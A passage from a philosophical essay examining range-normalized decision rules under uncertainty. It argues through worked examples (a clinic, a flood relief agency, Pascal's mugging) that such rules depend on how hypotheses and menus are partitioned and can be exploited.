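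Gustafsson argues that every plausible rule for choosing without credences has this problem, which might seem to excuse the normalizing agent too. His proof starts with two options worth (2, 1) and (1, 2) in two states, neither of which is more probable than the other. The options are equally good by symmetry. Splitting the second state turns them into (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which should still be equally good if duplicating a state doesn't matter. A third option, worth (2, 2, 1), is the second with its first and last payoffs swapped, so by symmetry it is as good as the second, and therefore as good as the first. But the third option dominates the first, because it is better in the middle state and equal in the other two.

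The proof doesn't apply to an agent that has credences. If the two original states each have credence one half, the two duplicates have a quarter each, so swapping payoffs between the first state and the last can change an act's expected utility. The clinic has credences, so it can use expected utility, which doesn't depend on the partition.

### Drawing the districts

How the clinic divides its list of hypotheses affects how much weight each drug gets. When there are only two options, the better one under each hypothesis gets that hypothesis's full weight, however small its lead, just as a candidate can win a whole electoral district by a few votes. Drug a is ten lives ahead in h1, and drug b is eight lives ahead in h2. If the clinic lists h1 and h2 as one hypothesis, drug a gets the full weight of that hypothesis and drug b's lead in h2 counts for nothing. If the clinic lists them separately,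 drug b gets the weight of h2.

Hypotheses don't have to be equally probable, whereas electoral districts usually must have roughly equal populations. A more probable hypothesis does carry more weight, as a bigger state does in an American presidential election. The only constraint on the division is that the option with the lower expected utility can't be better under every hypothesis, because then its expected utility would be higher. The option with the higher expected utility always wins if all the possibilities are grouped into one hypothesis. Whoever words the problem for the agent, including a mugger, can choose how to divide the possibilities.

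An agent that puts all the possibilities into a single hypothesis maximizes expected utility, because dividing by a single range doesn't change how its options rank. The more finely it splits the possibilities, the more differences in stakes normalization can remove. The rule's departures from expected utility therefore come entirely from the partition, and anyone who wants the agent to follow the rule needs to specify which partition to use.

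### Is one partition privileged?

An obvious candidate is the finest partition, in which each hypothesis is a complete possible world. Howard Sobel used complete worlds as the standard for calculating expected utility and proved that coarser partitions give the same result. *Statistical normalization methods* similarly takes complete moral theories, which evaluate every option in every possible situation, as "the bedrock question". It interprets a narrower moral claim as an average over the complete theories on which the claim is true.

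Gustafsson considers a principle that leads in the same direction. It treats two states as distinct if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. The principle has to consider all possible options, not just the available ones, because otherwise adding an option to the menu could change the list of states and therefore the ranking of the other options. But he admits that this probably makes the number of states extremely large. Almost any detail could make two worlds count as different states, since someone could offer a bet on it.

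The finest partition settles where to stop dividing, since a complete world can't be divided further. But the rule also ignores the most under that partition. With two drugs to choose between, the clinic would be holding a majority vote over worlds. It also couldn't do the calculation, because nobody can list complete worlds. An expected utility maximizer can use a rough list and know that a finer one would give the same totals, whereas the clinic's rough list led to drug a and a slightly finer one led to drug b.

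There may also be no fact about what some options would do in some worlds. Suppose a ticket has a 30% chance of winning $20, and the alternative is $1 for certain. If the ticket is a scratch card, whether it wins was settled when it was printed. The dollar is better in 70% of the agent's worlds, so an agent following the rule takes the dollar. Suppose instead that a truly random machine draws a number only if the agent buys the ticket. In a world where the agent doesn't buy it, perhaps nothing determines what the machine would have drawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about a coin that nobody tosses. If so, the agent can't divide its hypotheses by whether the ticket would win. The ticket is worth $6 in expectation, so the agent buys it. The odds and prizes are the same in both cases, so it's hard to see why the timing of the draw should change the agent's choice.

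Another proposal is to separate only possibilities that the agent can tell apart by evidence. This bases the partition on a fact about the agent's situation and lets the agent ignore distinctions it could never detect. But we still have to decide which evidence counts. Suppose a laboratory can test for the first strain, but the result takes a month and the clinic has to treat people today. If only evidence that arrives before the decision counts, the clinic has one undivided hypothesis and chooses drug a. If evidence that it could eventually get also counts, h1 is separate from everything else, and drug b wins by 0.725 to 0.275. In that case, the clinic's choice of drug depends on whether the laboratory offers a test whose result will arrive too late to use.

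Stuart Armstrong's proposal to "stratify" has a similar gap, since he gives no criterion for choosing which variables to stratify on. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* makes a related request: if we combine utility functions within groups and then combine the results, the outcome shouldn't depend on how we drew the groups.

The agent could also treat possibilities as separate hypotheses only when its values differ between them. This fits the reasons for normalizing, which were strongest for values with no common unit. The clinic measures everything in lives, so it would have a single hypothesis and would maximize expected utility. An agent that is unsure what to value would still have to decide how to count value systems.

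MacAskill and Ord call this the problem of theory-individuation and raise it as an objection to My Favorite Theory, the view that an agent should follow the moral theory it finds most credible. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival follows utilitarianism. If she then notices that her utilitarianism has two equally credible versions, each gets 30% and the rival becomes her favourite, even though both versions agree about the choice in front of her. Normalization avoids this reversal, since each version's 30% would count toward the same option. But its choice reverses when the versions disagree. If h1 and h2 in the clinic's table are two versions of one moral theory and K is a rival, the agent chooses a or b depending on whether it counts the versions as one theory.

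Gustafsson and Olle Torpman suggested treating two theories as versions of the same one only if the agent is certain that they will never require different actions from it. Applied strictly, this test separates h1 from h2 and nearly all other hypotheses from one another. Christian Tarsney's variant of My Favorite Theory, which Gustafsson describes, instead combines theories as far as their values are comparable, and chooses between groups of theories only where their values can't be compared.

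A normalizing agent could use Tarsney's idea and average utilities within each group of hypotheses that share a unit, then normalize between groups. Splitting a hypothesis within a group would then not affect the choice, for the same reason that it doesn't under expected utility. I think this is the best answer to the question of how to divide the hypotheses, but the rule would no longer apply to ordinary decisions about floods and diseases, and in some cases it would still be hard to tell which values share a unit.

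Aboodi's *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022) describes two people who are unsure whether it is wrong to eat fish. One has found a value function endorsed by Peter Singer and another endorsed by W. D. Ross, and has no reason to think that they use the same unit. The other, Inti, builds both of her hypotheses from her own conflicting intuitions and assumes that missing a tasty meal is equally bad on each. Avoiding the fish is worth −1 on both hypotheses, while eating it is worth 1 if animal suffering is negligible and −6 if it isn't. With equal credences, avoiding the fish has an expected value of −1 and eating it −2.5, so she should avoid it. If she normalized the two hypotheses separately, the options would tie at 0.5. So whether the two answers to a moral question belong in one group can depend on where the agent's doubts came from.

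### When a free test makes things worse

Even if the agent has settled on a partition, evidence will change what its hypotheses contain. Suppose the clinic faces a different outbreak, in which the virus also has two forms, K1 and K2:

| | h1 (credence 0.2) | h2 (credence 0.35) | K1 (credence 0.25) | K2 (credence 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug a | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drug b | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3.25 |

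The clinic again normalizes within two hypotheses, bacterium (H) and virus (K). Under H, drug a saves an average of 20 × 0.2 / 0.55 = 7.3 people and drug b saves 5.1. Drug a therefore does better under H, and the rule chooses it by 0.55 to 0.45.

Suppose the clinic can first run a free blood test, which is positive if the cause is h1 or K1 and negative if it is h2 or K2. After a positive result, the clinic's credence is 0.2 / 0.45 = 0.44 in the bacterium and 0.56 in the virus. The rule then selects drug b, although drug b would save one person if the cause is the virus and drug a would save twenty if the cause is the bacterium. After a negative result, drug b is better under both hypotheses. The clinic therefore gives drug b whatever the result, and saves 3.25 people in expectation instead of the 4 it would have saved without the test.

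If the clinic can predict this, it will refuse the test, because testing amounts to choosing drug b and the clinic's current scores rank drug a higher. It would even accept a loss to avoid testing. Suppose the only way out of the test is to give drug a in a hurry, in which case two more people die whatever the cause of the outbreak. Drug a still saves more people than drug b under H, 5.3 compared with 5.1, so its score is still higher, at 0.55 to 0.45. The clinic would then save two people in expectation.

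An expected utility maximizer would run the test, give drug a after a positive result and drug b after a negative one, and save 0.2 × 20 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 7 people in expectation.

That is an instance of a theorem by I. J. Good, which Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, sets out. An expected utility maximizer never expects to do worse by accepting free information before it chooses, and expects to do better unless some option would be best whatever it learned. In symbols, for possible results E and options f,

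Σ p(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f),

where each "max" picks out the best option. The agent could always ignore the result and take the option it would have taken anyway. Given any particular result, the best option is at least as good as that one. Averaging over the results gives the inequality, because an option's expected utilities after each result average out to its expected utility now.

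That last step is partition invariance again, with the test's possible results as the partition, and it fails for normalized scores. Drug a now scores 0.55. After the test, it will score 0.44 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.55, for an average of 0.2. Drug b now scores 0.45, but its average after the test is 0.8. The test splits the clinic's two hypotheses into four, and these averages are exactly the scores the drugs would have had if the clinic had listed all four from the start.

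Decision theorists often count refusing free information as a mark against a theory, but Neth thinks this needs qualification. Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain it will update its credences correctly, and nobody should be certain of that. Someone at a racetrack may be better off not listening to a stranger's tips if she suspects that he could talk her into a bad bet. Even an expected utility maximizer can therefore have good reason to refuse information. This reason doesn't apply to the clinic, since we can suppose it is certain that it will update correctly. The clinic avoids the test because it knows that it will weigh the same lives differently afterwards. Under H, the range is 2.2 before the test and 20 after a positive result, so the effective weight of the bacterium falls from 36% to 4%, while its credence falls only from 55% to 44%.

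### Keeping the ranges fixed

Committing to a plan before the test would help here. If the clinic applied the rule to every such plan, giving drug a after a positive result and drug b after a negative one would score 0.75, compared with 0.68 for always giving drug b and 0.32 for always giving drug a. But after a positive result, the clinic would have to give drug a even though the rule would then recommend drug b, so this approach is open to the objections to resolute choice.

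Alternatively, the clinic could calculate its ranges once and keep them. If it still divides by 2.2 for a bacterium and 1 for a virus after the test, it gives drug a after a positive result and drug b after a negative one, and saves seven people in expectation. But the 2.2 depends on the clinic's credences in the two strains when it did the calculation. A second clinic that calculates its ranges after the positive result gets 20 for the bacterium and gives drug b. The two clinics have the same evidence, credences and values, but treat their patients differently because one calculated its ranges earlier.

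The broad method in *Statistical normalization methods* has a similar problem, because it depends on how likely the agent is to face each option. The paper rejects using the agent's current credences, because the comparison between theories would then shift as the agent learned. An agent might choose one option knowing that it would then wish it had chosen another. The paper instead uses the agent's fundamental prior, the credences it had before any evidence. Gustafsson objects that what someone should do now can't plausibly depend on their past credences.

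On the finest partition, it doesn't matter when the clinic calculates the ranges. The range within a single world depends only on what the options would do there, so learning can't change it as long as the menu stays the same. The ranges are 20 for h1, 8 for h2 and 1 for each form of the virus. Dividing the utilities in each world by a fixed number produces another utility function, and the clinic maximizes the expected value of that function. By Good's theorem, the clinic therefore never has a reason, by its own standards, to refuse free information.

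But on this scale drug b scores higher before the test, by 0.8 to 0.2, and after either result. The clinic is now consistent over time because it always gives drug b. It is therefore indifferent to the test, and it saves 3.25 people in expectation with or without it. After a positive result, it still gives up a 44% chance of saving twenty people for a 56% chance of saving one.

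## What happens when different worlds offer different options?

In the examples so far, the agent had the same options under every hypothesis and knew what they were. The relief agency could send its truck either way wherever the flood was, and the clinic could give either drug whatever the cause of the outbreak. But people often don't know what they can do. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, describes someone choosing between going to a movie and staying home with a book. He would enjoy the movie more, but he can get there only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The possibility of a strike should affect his decision, but the expected utility of going to the movie is the average value of what happens if he goes. He can go only if the buses are running, so the calculation leaves out the possibility that he can't.

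Leonard Savage's decision theory represents an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. In an example from Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* (2020), eating an unfamiliar berry assigns a pleasant snack to states where the berry is a blueberry and a nasty one to states where it is a poisonous tutsan berry. Every act is therefore available in every state. "Go to the movie" doesn't fit this definition, because it has no outcome in states where the man can't get there. Decision analysts replace it with something like "try to go to the movie", which gets him to the cinema in some states and leaves him at an empty bus stop in others.

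The replacement turns doubt about the agent's abilities into doubt about the state of the world. Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of uncertainty*, argue that an agent that doesn't know what an act would lead to can treat this as uncertainty about the state of the world, but only by making that uncertainty more severe. This makes the calculation harder for an expected utility maximizer. An agent that normalizes has the further problem that its choice can depend on how finely it divides the states.

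It is also unclear which attempts count as options. Schwarz, in *What are our options? (again)*, imagines Bob, who suspects that a button is a light switch. Bob's option is to press the button, not to turn on the light by pressing it, because he has to consider what else the button might do. Pollock argues that no ordinary action is certain to succeed. Even trying can be beyond an agent's power, and Schwarz points out that whether she can make a decision at all may depend on facts she doesn't know, such as whether she has enough energy.

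### Trying to pull a stuck lever

Suppose we set these difficulties aside and measure each range over a common menu of attempts. A lock-keeper could save 500 people from a flood by pulling a lever, but he has 0.6 credence that it has rusted solid. His options are to try to pull it or to leave it alone. Trying is far better if the lever moves, and only gives him a sore arm if it is stuck. He should try, since he would save 200 people in expectation. But with two options the rule is a majority vote weighted by credence, so leaving the lever alone wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

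If we didn't count pulling a stuck lever as an option, the stuck world would contain only one option. Its utility range would be zero, so the lock-keeper would ignore that world and pull the lever, which would score 0.4 against 0 for the alternative. The two descriptions differ only in whether a futile attempt counts as an option, which changes expected utility only by the harm of a sore arm.

The cause is a discontinuity in the rule. Let x and y be two options. In a world with credence 0.9, x is better by one millionth of a unit. In a world with credence 0.1, y is better by a million units. The rule chooses x by 0.9 to 0.1, although y's expected utility is higher by almost 100,000. If the difference in the likely world is exactly zero, that world contributes nothing to either score, and the rule chooses y by 0.1 to 0.

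We can see what happens by varying x's advantage in the likely world, d. The score of x minus the score of y is

- 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if d is positive, however small,
- 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 if d is zero,
- −0.9 − 0.1 = −1 if d is negative, however small.

The likely world's contribution stays the same as d shrinks, because the range is also d, and d × 0.9 / d is 0.9 for every positive d. An agency that records outcomes to the nearest whole unit would therefore choose y, while an agency with the same information that records them to seven decimal places would choose x.

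In Stuart Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, the divisor can also be zero, which gives a utility function infinite weight. He interprets this as a lexicographic preference, meaning the agent must pick an option that is best according to that utility function and can use its other utility functions only to break ties. For a world with zero range, this gives the same result as ignoring the world, since every option ties for best there. This interpretation doesn't help when the range is a millionth, because the weight is then very large but finite.

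A minimum range does remove the jump. The agent picks a floor r and divides by whichever is larger, r or the actual range:

score(a, h) = [u(a, h) − m(h)] / max(R(h), r).

With a floor of one unit, x's advantage of a millionth adds only 0.0000009 to its total, while y still gets 0.1 from the unlikely world, so the rule chooses y. The likely world's contribution now shrinks smoothly to zero as d approaches zero. A similar floor of one life leads the lock-keeper to try the lever.

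But the floor only changes how large an advantage in the likely world must be to outweigh a much larger one in the other. The agent chooses x again once 0.9 × d is greater than 0.1, so an advantage of 0.12 units in the likely world outweighs a million units in the other. Raising the floor raises this threshold. Once the floor is at least as high as every range, the agent divides by the same number in every world and therefore maximizes expected utility. The size of the floor determines how much the agent normalizes, but the rule doesn't specify that size.

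A floor also requires a common unit. The lock-keeper can set his floor at one life because he counts lives in both worlds. Someone comparing moral theories without a common unit can't set a floor of one, because multiplying a theory's utilities by a thousand would lift it above the floor without changing anything the theory implies. So only agents that could have compared the stakes directly can use this repair.

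### Counting what the agent could do later

The lock-keeper's sore arm mattered because, in the stuck world, nothing else was at stake in the present choice. But he will have other chances to save people whether or not this lever moves. If he measures each world's range over everything he could still achieve there, including through later choices, both ranges will be large and his arm will count for almost nothing. Suppose he could save 1,000 people over his career in either world. Trying the lever then gets 0.4 × 500 / 1,000 = 0.2 from the world where it moves, which outweighs his sore arm, so he tries it.

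This works because his future is equally promising in both worlds. Suppose instead that a health agency thinks its government funding is equally likely to be renewed or to lapse. If the funding is renewed, the agency could save 1,000 people from now on. If it lapses, the agency could save ten before it closes. Today it must choose between two purchases. It can buy first doses of a vaccine that works only with a second dose next year. These will save five people if the funding is renewed and no one if it lapses. Or it can buy supplies for a local clinic, which will save five people if the funding lapses and no one extra if it is renewed.

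Each purchase has a 50% chance of saving five people, so their expected utilities are equal. They also tie if the agency measures the ranges over only its current options, because both ranges are 5. If it measures them over its whole future, with saving nobody as the worst course, the range is 1,000 if funding is renewed and 10 if it lapses. The vaccine then scores 0.5 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.0025 and the clinic supplies score 0.5 × 5 / 10 = 0.25. A lapse in funding therefore has 100 times the effective weight of a renewal, although the agency considers them equally likely.

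The rule gives each life saved more weight in the world where the agency can save fewer people. The agency would buy the clinic supplies even if it were 99% confident of renewal, since 0.99 × 5 / 1,000 is slightly less than 0.01 × 5 / 10. At even credences, the vaccine would have to save more than 500 people to outrank supplies that save five.

A world loses more weight as the agency's prospects there improve. If a donor promises to double what the agency can achieve after a renewal, the range in that world rises to 2,000 and its effective weight relative to the other world halves. The people there who need the vaccine today need it as much as before, but the agency now gives them half as much weight. Large universes lost weight in Armstrong's proposal for the same reason. An agent that wanted a world to count for more could destroy some of its own opportunities there.

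The agency's goal is to save people, and surviving is worth no less to someone because the agency will go on to save hundreds of others. Five lives are half of what the agency could achieve after a lapse and only 0.5% of what it could achieve after a renewal, but this difference doesn't justify the shift. It would be relevant if the agency's goal were to fulfil as much of its potential as possible.

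What an agent "could achieve" is also ambiguous. Schwarz describes someone who has two berries and knows that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can make a decision that would result in her eating the blueberry, but she doesn't know enough to decide to eat the blueberry.

Suppose that if the funding lapses, the agency will also have one chance to open a safe containing medicine for another 1,000 people, but everyone has forgotten the three-digit code, and only one of the thousand possible codes works. If opening the safe counts as something the agency could achieve, the range after a lapse is 1,010, and a lapse and a renewal have about the same weight. If the agency can count only the expected results of plans it knows how to carry out, guessing adds one life in expectation. The range is then 11, and a lapse has about 91 times the weight of a renewal.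 Using complete possible worlds would make the range 1,010, since each world specifies the code. But the range would then also have to include every success that a lucky guess could bring, such as winning any lottery the agency could afford to enter.

### Every conceivable option

We could try to avoid these differences by measuring every range over the same list of all conceivable options. *Statistical normalization methods* attributes to Sepielli the suggestion that we normalize moral theories this way. Sepielli thought this version of Lockhart's principle had serious flaws too. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object that an option's value can depend on the menu, as it did with Sen's last apple, so "take an apple" has no single value. We could list taking the last apple separately, but then the list would have to include every option paired with every menu on which it might appear.

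Savage's theory already assumes something close to this proposal for worlds. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes his Rectangular Field Assumption, which requires an agent to have preferences among all functions from states to outcomes, including ones it considers impossible. For example, one function might assign a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

Savage's acts can pair any outcome with any state, so the same best and worst outcomes are available in every state. If an outcome's utility doesn't depend on the state, every state therefore has the same range of utilities. Savage's axioms also imply that utility is bounded, so this range is finite. Normalizing over all of Savage's acts is then the same as maximizing expected utility. The health agency would give equal weight to a renewal and a lapse, because Savage's acts include one that ends all disease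 in either case.

This removes the problems by making the normalization have no effect. Someone who wants the rule to differ from expected utility needs a shorter list, and there is a good reason to prefer one. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects to making an agent rank acts it believes are impossible. It favours Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's theory, in which agents have preferences only among propositions they consider possible. Under that restriction, the agency can no longer count an act that ends all disease among its options, and the best it can do again depends on its funding.

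### The menus an agent expects

*Statistical normalization methods* favours the broad method, which instead averages the range over menus, weighting each menu by the agent's fundamental prior. The paper assumes that an agent's credences about its options are independent of its credences in moral theories. This assumption is reasonable for most theories, since the truth of Kantianism doesn't determine whether a murderer will come to the door. But it is false for the health agency, because the funding determines which choices the agency will face.

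The agency therefore has to decide which menus to average over. If it uses the same menus for both worlds, it has to work out how much next year's vaccination campaign would achieve in a world with no money to run it. If it uses only the menus it would face in each world, the result depends on whether a renewal brings more choices or bigger ones.

Suppose that after a lapse it will face two choices, including today's, each affecting five lives. If a renewal would bring 200 choices of that size, the total at stake is 1,000 lives, but the average range is still 5, so the two worlds have equal weight. If a renewal would instead bring one choice beyond today's, affecting 995 lives, the total is again 1,000, but the average range is (5 + 995) / 2 = 500, so a lapse has 100 times the weight of a renewal.

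| How the agency sets the range | Range if renewed | Range if lapsed | Weight of a lapse relative to a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present menu | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Everything it could still achieve | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Every conceivable option | same in both | same in both | 1 |
| Average menu, if a renewal brings more choices | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Average menu, if a renewal brings a bigger choice | 500 | 5 | 100 |

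In every row, today's purchase saves five people in one world or the other. An expected utility maximizer wouldn't need to choose among the rows, because it can compare today's purchases without knowing what else it will be able to do, as long as its later opportunities don't depend on what it buys today.

### Options that branch or repeat

Averaging over menus also requires the agency to count its choices, and there may be no natural way to count them. If the board of a renewed agency approves 200 small projects one at a time, the average range is 5. If it approves the whole programme at a single meeting, it makes one choice with a range of 1,000. If the agency also plans everything at one meeting after a lapse, the range there is 10. A lapse then has 100 times the weight of a renewal, instead of the same weight, just because the board holds fewer meetings.

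Armstrong raises a similar question about methods that compare a utility function's best policy with a random one. If option A leads to twenty later choices and B leads to none, a random policy might pick A half the time, or it might treat all twenty-one endings as equally likely. His own method avoids the question, because picking a utility function at random doesn't require counting options. The range over complete plans also avoids it, because breaking a plan into more steps doesn't change the best or worst outcome it can lead to.

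Duplicates cause similar trouble for methods based on averages. *Moral Uncertainty* gives an example with four options and two theories:

| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. If the agent notices two ways of doing D, with no morally relevant difference between them, and lists D twice, the mean becomes 8 for T1 and 12.4 for T2, and the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. Normalizing by variance then reduces T2's influence relative to T1's, which can change the decision. With 0.39 credence in T1 and 0.61 in T2, the agent would choose D from the original list, where D's weighted total is 13.42 and A's is 13.12. After the agent lists D twice and divides each theory's values by its new standard deviation, D gets 1.65 and A gets 1.66, so the agent switches to A.

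*Moral Uncertainty* solves this by giving each option a size. If A, B, C and D each make up a quarter of the possibilities, the two versions of D share a quarter, so the variances stay at 54. But the agent has to assign the sizes. If it had started with five options and given each a fifth, the variances would have been 59.2 and 66.2.

Range normalization doesn't need sizes, because both theories have a range of 18 however many times D appears. The agent therefore chooses D either way. This is an advantage over variance normalization, but it protects only against exact copies. If x and y from the earlier example are equally good in the world with credence 0.9, the rule chooses y for its advantage of a million units in the other world. But if we add a near-copy of x that is a millionth of a unit better than both in the likely world, the near-copy scores 0.9 and y scores 0.1. The agent then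 gives up a 10% chance of a million units for a 90% chance of a millionth of a unit.

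## Who can exploit an agent that follows the rule?

People who can add options to the agent's menu, describe its problem or supply its figures can use the rule for their own ends. In the last example, whoever added the near-copy to the menu led the agent to give up a 10% chance of a million units, without taking anything away from it or telling it anything false. An agent that foresees its own behaviour may sacrifice something to prevent that behaviour.

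### Someone who controls the menu

If the relief agency follows the rule, a landowner in the southern district can get it to send its truck south by giving it the key to the dam. Opening the dam then becomes one of the agency's options, which widens the northern range, so the agency sends the truck south. The landowner doesn't have to pay a bribe or make a credible threat to open the dam himself. An expected utility maximizer with the key would leave the dam closed and still send the truck north.

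Economists have studied the same effect in shoppers. *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) describes a person who gives less weight to an attribute the more widely the available options differ on it. Job X pays $100,000 with 199 days off, and job Y pays $110,000 with 189. Someone who values a day off at $1,000 is indifferent between them. Job Z pays $120,000 with only 119 days off, which is much worse overall, but adding it to the list makes the person choose Y. It doubles the range of salaries and multiplies the range of days off by eight, so days off lose more weight than salary does, and Y's extra $10,000 outweighs the ten days it gives up. Somerville (2022) tested the model in a laboratory by varying the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Participants bought more when a price increase widened the range of prices on offer.

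If we replace attributes with hypotheses and make each weight inversely proportional to the range, the model becomes the per-hypothesis rule. In that limiting case, according to Bushong and colleagues, an exploiter can make either of two options beat the other, as long as the option the exploiter wants to win is better in at least one respect. The exploiter does this by adding a third option that is catastrophic wherever that option is worse and unremarkable everywhere else.

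Ignoring dominated options, as Gonczarowski and Segev propose, doesn't stop an exploiter who can adjust the option so that it is no longer dominated. Suppose that opening the dam in a southern flood would divert some of the water and save 101 people, one more than sending the truck south, but in a northern flood would still kill 9,800. Opening the dam is now the best option in a southern flood, so nothing dominates it and it counts toward the ranges. Sending the truck south scores 0.98, sending it north 0.6 and opening the dam 0.4, so the agent still sends the truck south.

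Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, treats this sensitivity to the menu as a strength. He studies elections in which each voter's scores are stretched to fill the whole scale, and asks how easily a dishonest organizer could rig the result. In one example, seven voters give candidate *a* the top score of 2 and candidate *b* 0, four give *b* 2 and *a* 0, and another four give *b* 1 and *a* 0. Stretching turns the last group's 1 into a 2, so *b* wins by 16 points to 14. If a third candidate, *c*, stands and only the last group gives *c* any points, scoring *c* at 2, their 1 for *b* stays a 1. Candidate *a* then wins with 14 points to 12 for *b* and 8 for *c*. In ordinary range voting, which doesn't stretch scores, adding candidates can never turn a losing candidate into the winner. Normalized voting makes this possible, but Menton proves that working out which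 candidates to add is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Several other ways of rigging an election, such as removing candidates, are easy to plan under ordinary range voting but NP-hard under the normalized version.

NP-hardness offers the agency little protection because it concerns the worst cases, with many voters and a fixed list of possible candidates whose effects interfere with one another. The landowner has only two hypotheses to consider and can do the arithmetic by hand. If he can also design the option himself, he doesn't need to search a list.

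His northern neighbours can respond by giving the agency a key to the levee, which would kill people in a southern flood. If the dam would kill d hundred people and the levee l hundred, truck south wins when

d > 1 + 3 × l.

If the levee would kill 4,900 people, the landowner needs a dam that would kill more than 14,800. Each side can always counter the other by adding an option that would kill enough people, so whoever adds the last option decides where the truck goes.

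In the model of Bushong and colleagues, a firm can end such a contest with a "prophylactic decoy", marketing products that nobody will buy. These widen the ranges so much that a rival's decoys can no longer make a clearly inferior product win. This defense works only if the weights never fall below some positive minimum, but under the rule an exploiter can push them arbitrarily close to zero.

The agency could adopt such a minimum. One of the model's weighting formulas, leaving out a small constant, is

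weight = (1 − ρ) + ρ / R,

where R is the range and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of normalization. Let ρ be one half and count lives in hundreds. The northern weight can't fall below 0.5, so truck north is always worth at least 0.6 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The southern weight can't exceed 1, so truck south is worth at most 0.4, and no key can send the truck south. The same is true for any ρ below two thirds. But like the lock-keeper's floor, the formula requires a common unit.

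### Someone who controls the description

Protection against Pascal's mugging is one of the rule's main attractions. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), the stranger instead promises a reward for Pascal's wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and has a credence of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger would keep any promise. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which are worth 100 days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

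Suppose a stranger demands a payment worth 5 lives from the relief agency and promises to save 10^15 lives in return. The agency has credence 10^−9 that he is telling the truth. An expected utility maximizer pays, because the promise is worth a million lives in expectation. If the agency follows the rule and lists the stranger's claim as a separate hypothesis, paying scores 10^−9 and refusing scores almost 1. The agency refuses, and would still refuse if he promised a trillion times as much.

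But the agency may not have listed the claim separately. If its hypotheses are still a northern flood and a southern flood, each leaves open whether the stranger has the powers he claims. Paying gains about a million lives on average under either hypothesis, so paying scores 1, refusing scores 0, and the agency pays. With only two options to compare, the stranger succeeds if his claim is included in hypotheses that together have more than half the credence.

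He therefore has a reason to keep the agency from treating his honesty as a separate question. He might say that he will keep his promise wherever the river floods, and ask the agency to consider the two floods in turn. No practical list of hypotheses separates every possibility, so the agency needs a reason to separate the cases where he is honest from those where he is not.

A stranger who wants the truck sent south can use an incredible claim without asking for payment. He gives the agency a button and says that pressing it during a northern flood would kill 10^15 people. The agency gives this claim credence 10^−9, so pressing the button in a northern flood would kill a million people in expectation. This widens the northern range from 200 lives to 1,000,200, so truck south scores 0.9999 and truck north scores 0.6. An expected utility maximizer with the same credence leaves the button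 alone and sends the truck north.

Listing every possibility separately would protect the agency from both strangers but expose it to a bookmaker. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a game that ruins anyone who treats probabilities of 1/20 or less as zero. The player rolls a twenty-sided die, wins a penny on 1 to 19 and loses a fortune on 20. An agent that follows the rule and lists each face as a hypothesis also accepts this game, by 0.95 to 0.05. The bookmaker can do better by paying the agent a penny on 1 to 11 and collecting $1,000 on 12 to 20. The agent accepts by 0.55 to 0.45, and the bookmaker makes about $450 per roll on average.

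The agent's choices also depend on the size of each offer. It accepts every roll of the original game when the rolls are offered one at a time. If it has to accept or refuse a package of rolls, it accepts 13 but refuses 14, because the chance of never rolling a 20 drops from 51% to 49%. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* finds a similar reversal in an agent whose credence falls faster than the promised reward rises. Such an agent might refuse a mugger who asks for $20 but give in to one who asks for a penny 2,000 times, promising 1/2,000 of the reward each time.

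The agent could refuse the bookmaker by grouping all twenty faces into one hypothesis, under which it would lose $450 on average. But grouping possibilities together is what exposes it to the mugger. An agent that uses complete possible worlds as its hypotheses refuses the mugger and accepts the bet, whereas an agent with a single hypothesis, which is an expected utility maximizer, gives in to the mugger and refuses the bet. To refuse both, the agent would have to put the mugger's claim in a separate hypothesis but group the faces of the die. It would then be deciding case by case which stakes to take seriously, and the rule does not specify how to do that.

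### The agent itself

The agency can also predict how controls on the dam would change its decision. Suppose the dam has no controls yet, but an engineer will install them tomorrow, just before the truck leaves, unless the agency cancels the work today. The agency knows it will send the truck south if the controls are installed and north if they aren't. Its choice today is therefore between truck north and truck south, and the rule favours north when those are the only two results to compare. So the agency cancels the work, even though the controls are free and it would never use them.

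The agency would also sacrifice lives to cancel the controls. Suppose cancelling uses up supplies that would have saved 199 people wherever the flood was. In a northern flood, cancelling is still better by one life, since 200 − 199 = 1 and sending the truck south would save nobody there, so cancelling wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The agency's expected result is then 0.6 × 200 − 199 = −79 lives, compared with 40 if it had accepted the controls and sent the truck south. It gives up 199 lives to avoid a change of mind that would have lowered the expected number saved by 80.

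An outsider can get money from the agency this way. The engineer offers to install the controls for free unless the agency pays him not to. An expected utility maximizer would let him install them, because an option it doesn't use does it no harm. The normalizing agency pays, and the engineer can repeat the scheme the following week with a design for the levee.

Instead of cancelling the controls, the agency could order the driver today to go north whatever happens, or hand tomorrow's decision to someone else. Its ideal successor would keep using today's effective weights, 0.43 for the north and 0.57 for the south, even if the options changed later. So an agent that follows the rule would want its successors to stop following it. The clinic avoided a free blood test for a similar reason, but the test would have changed the clinic's credences, whereas the agency learns nothing overnight.

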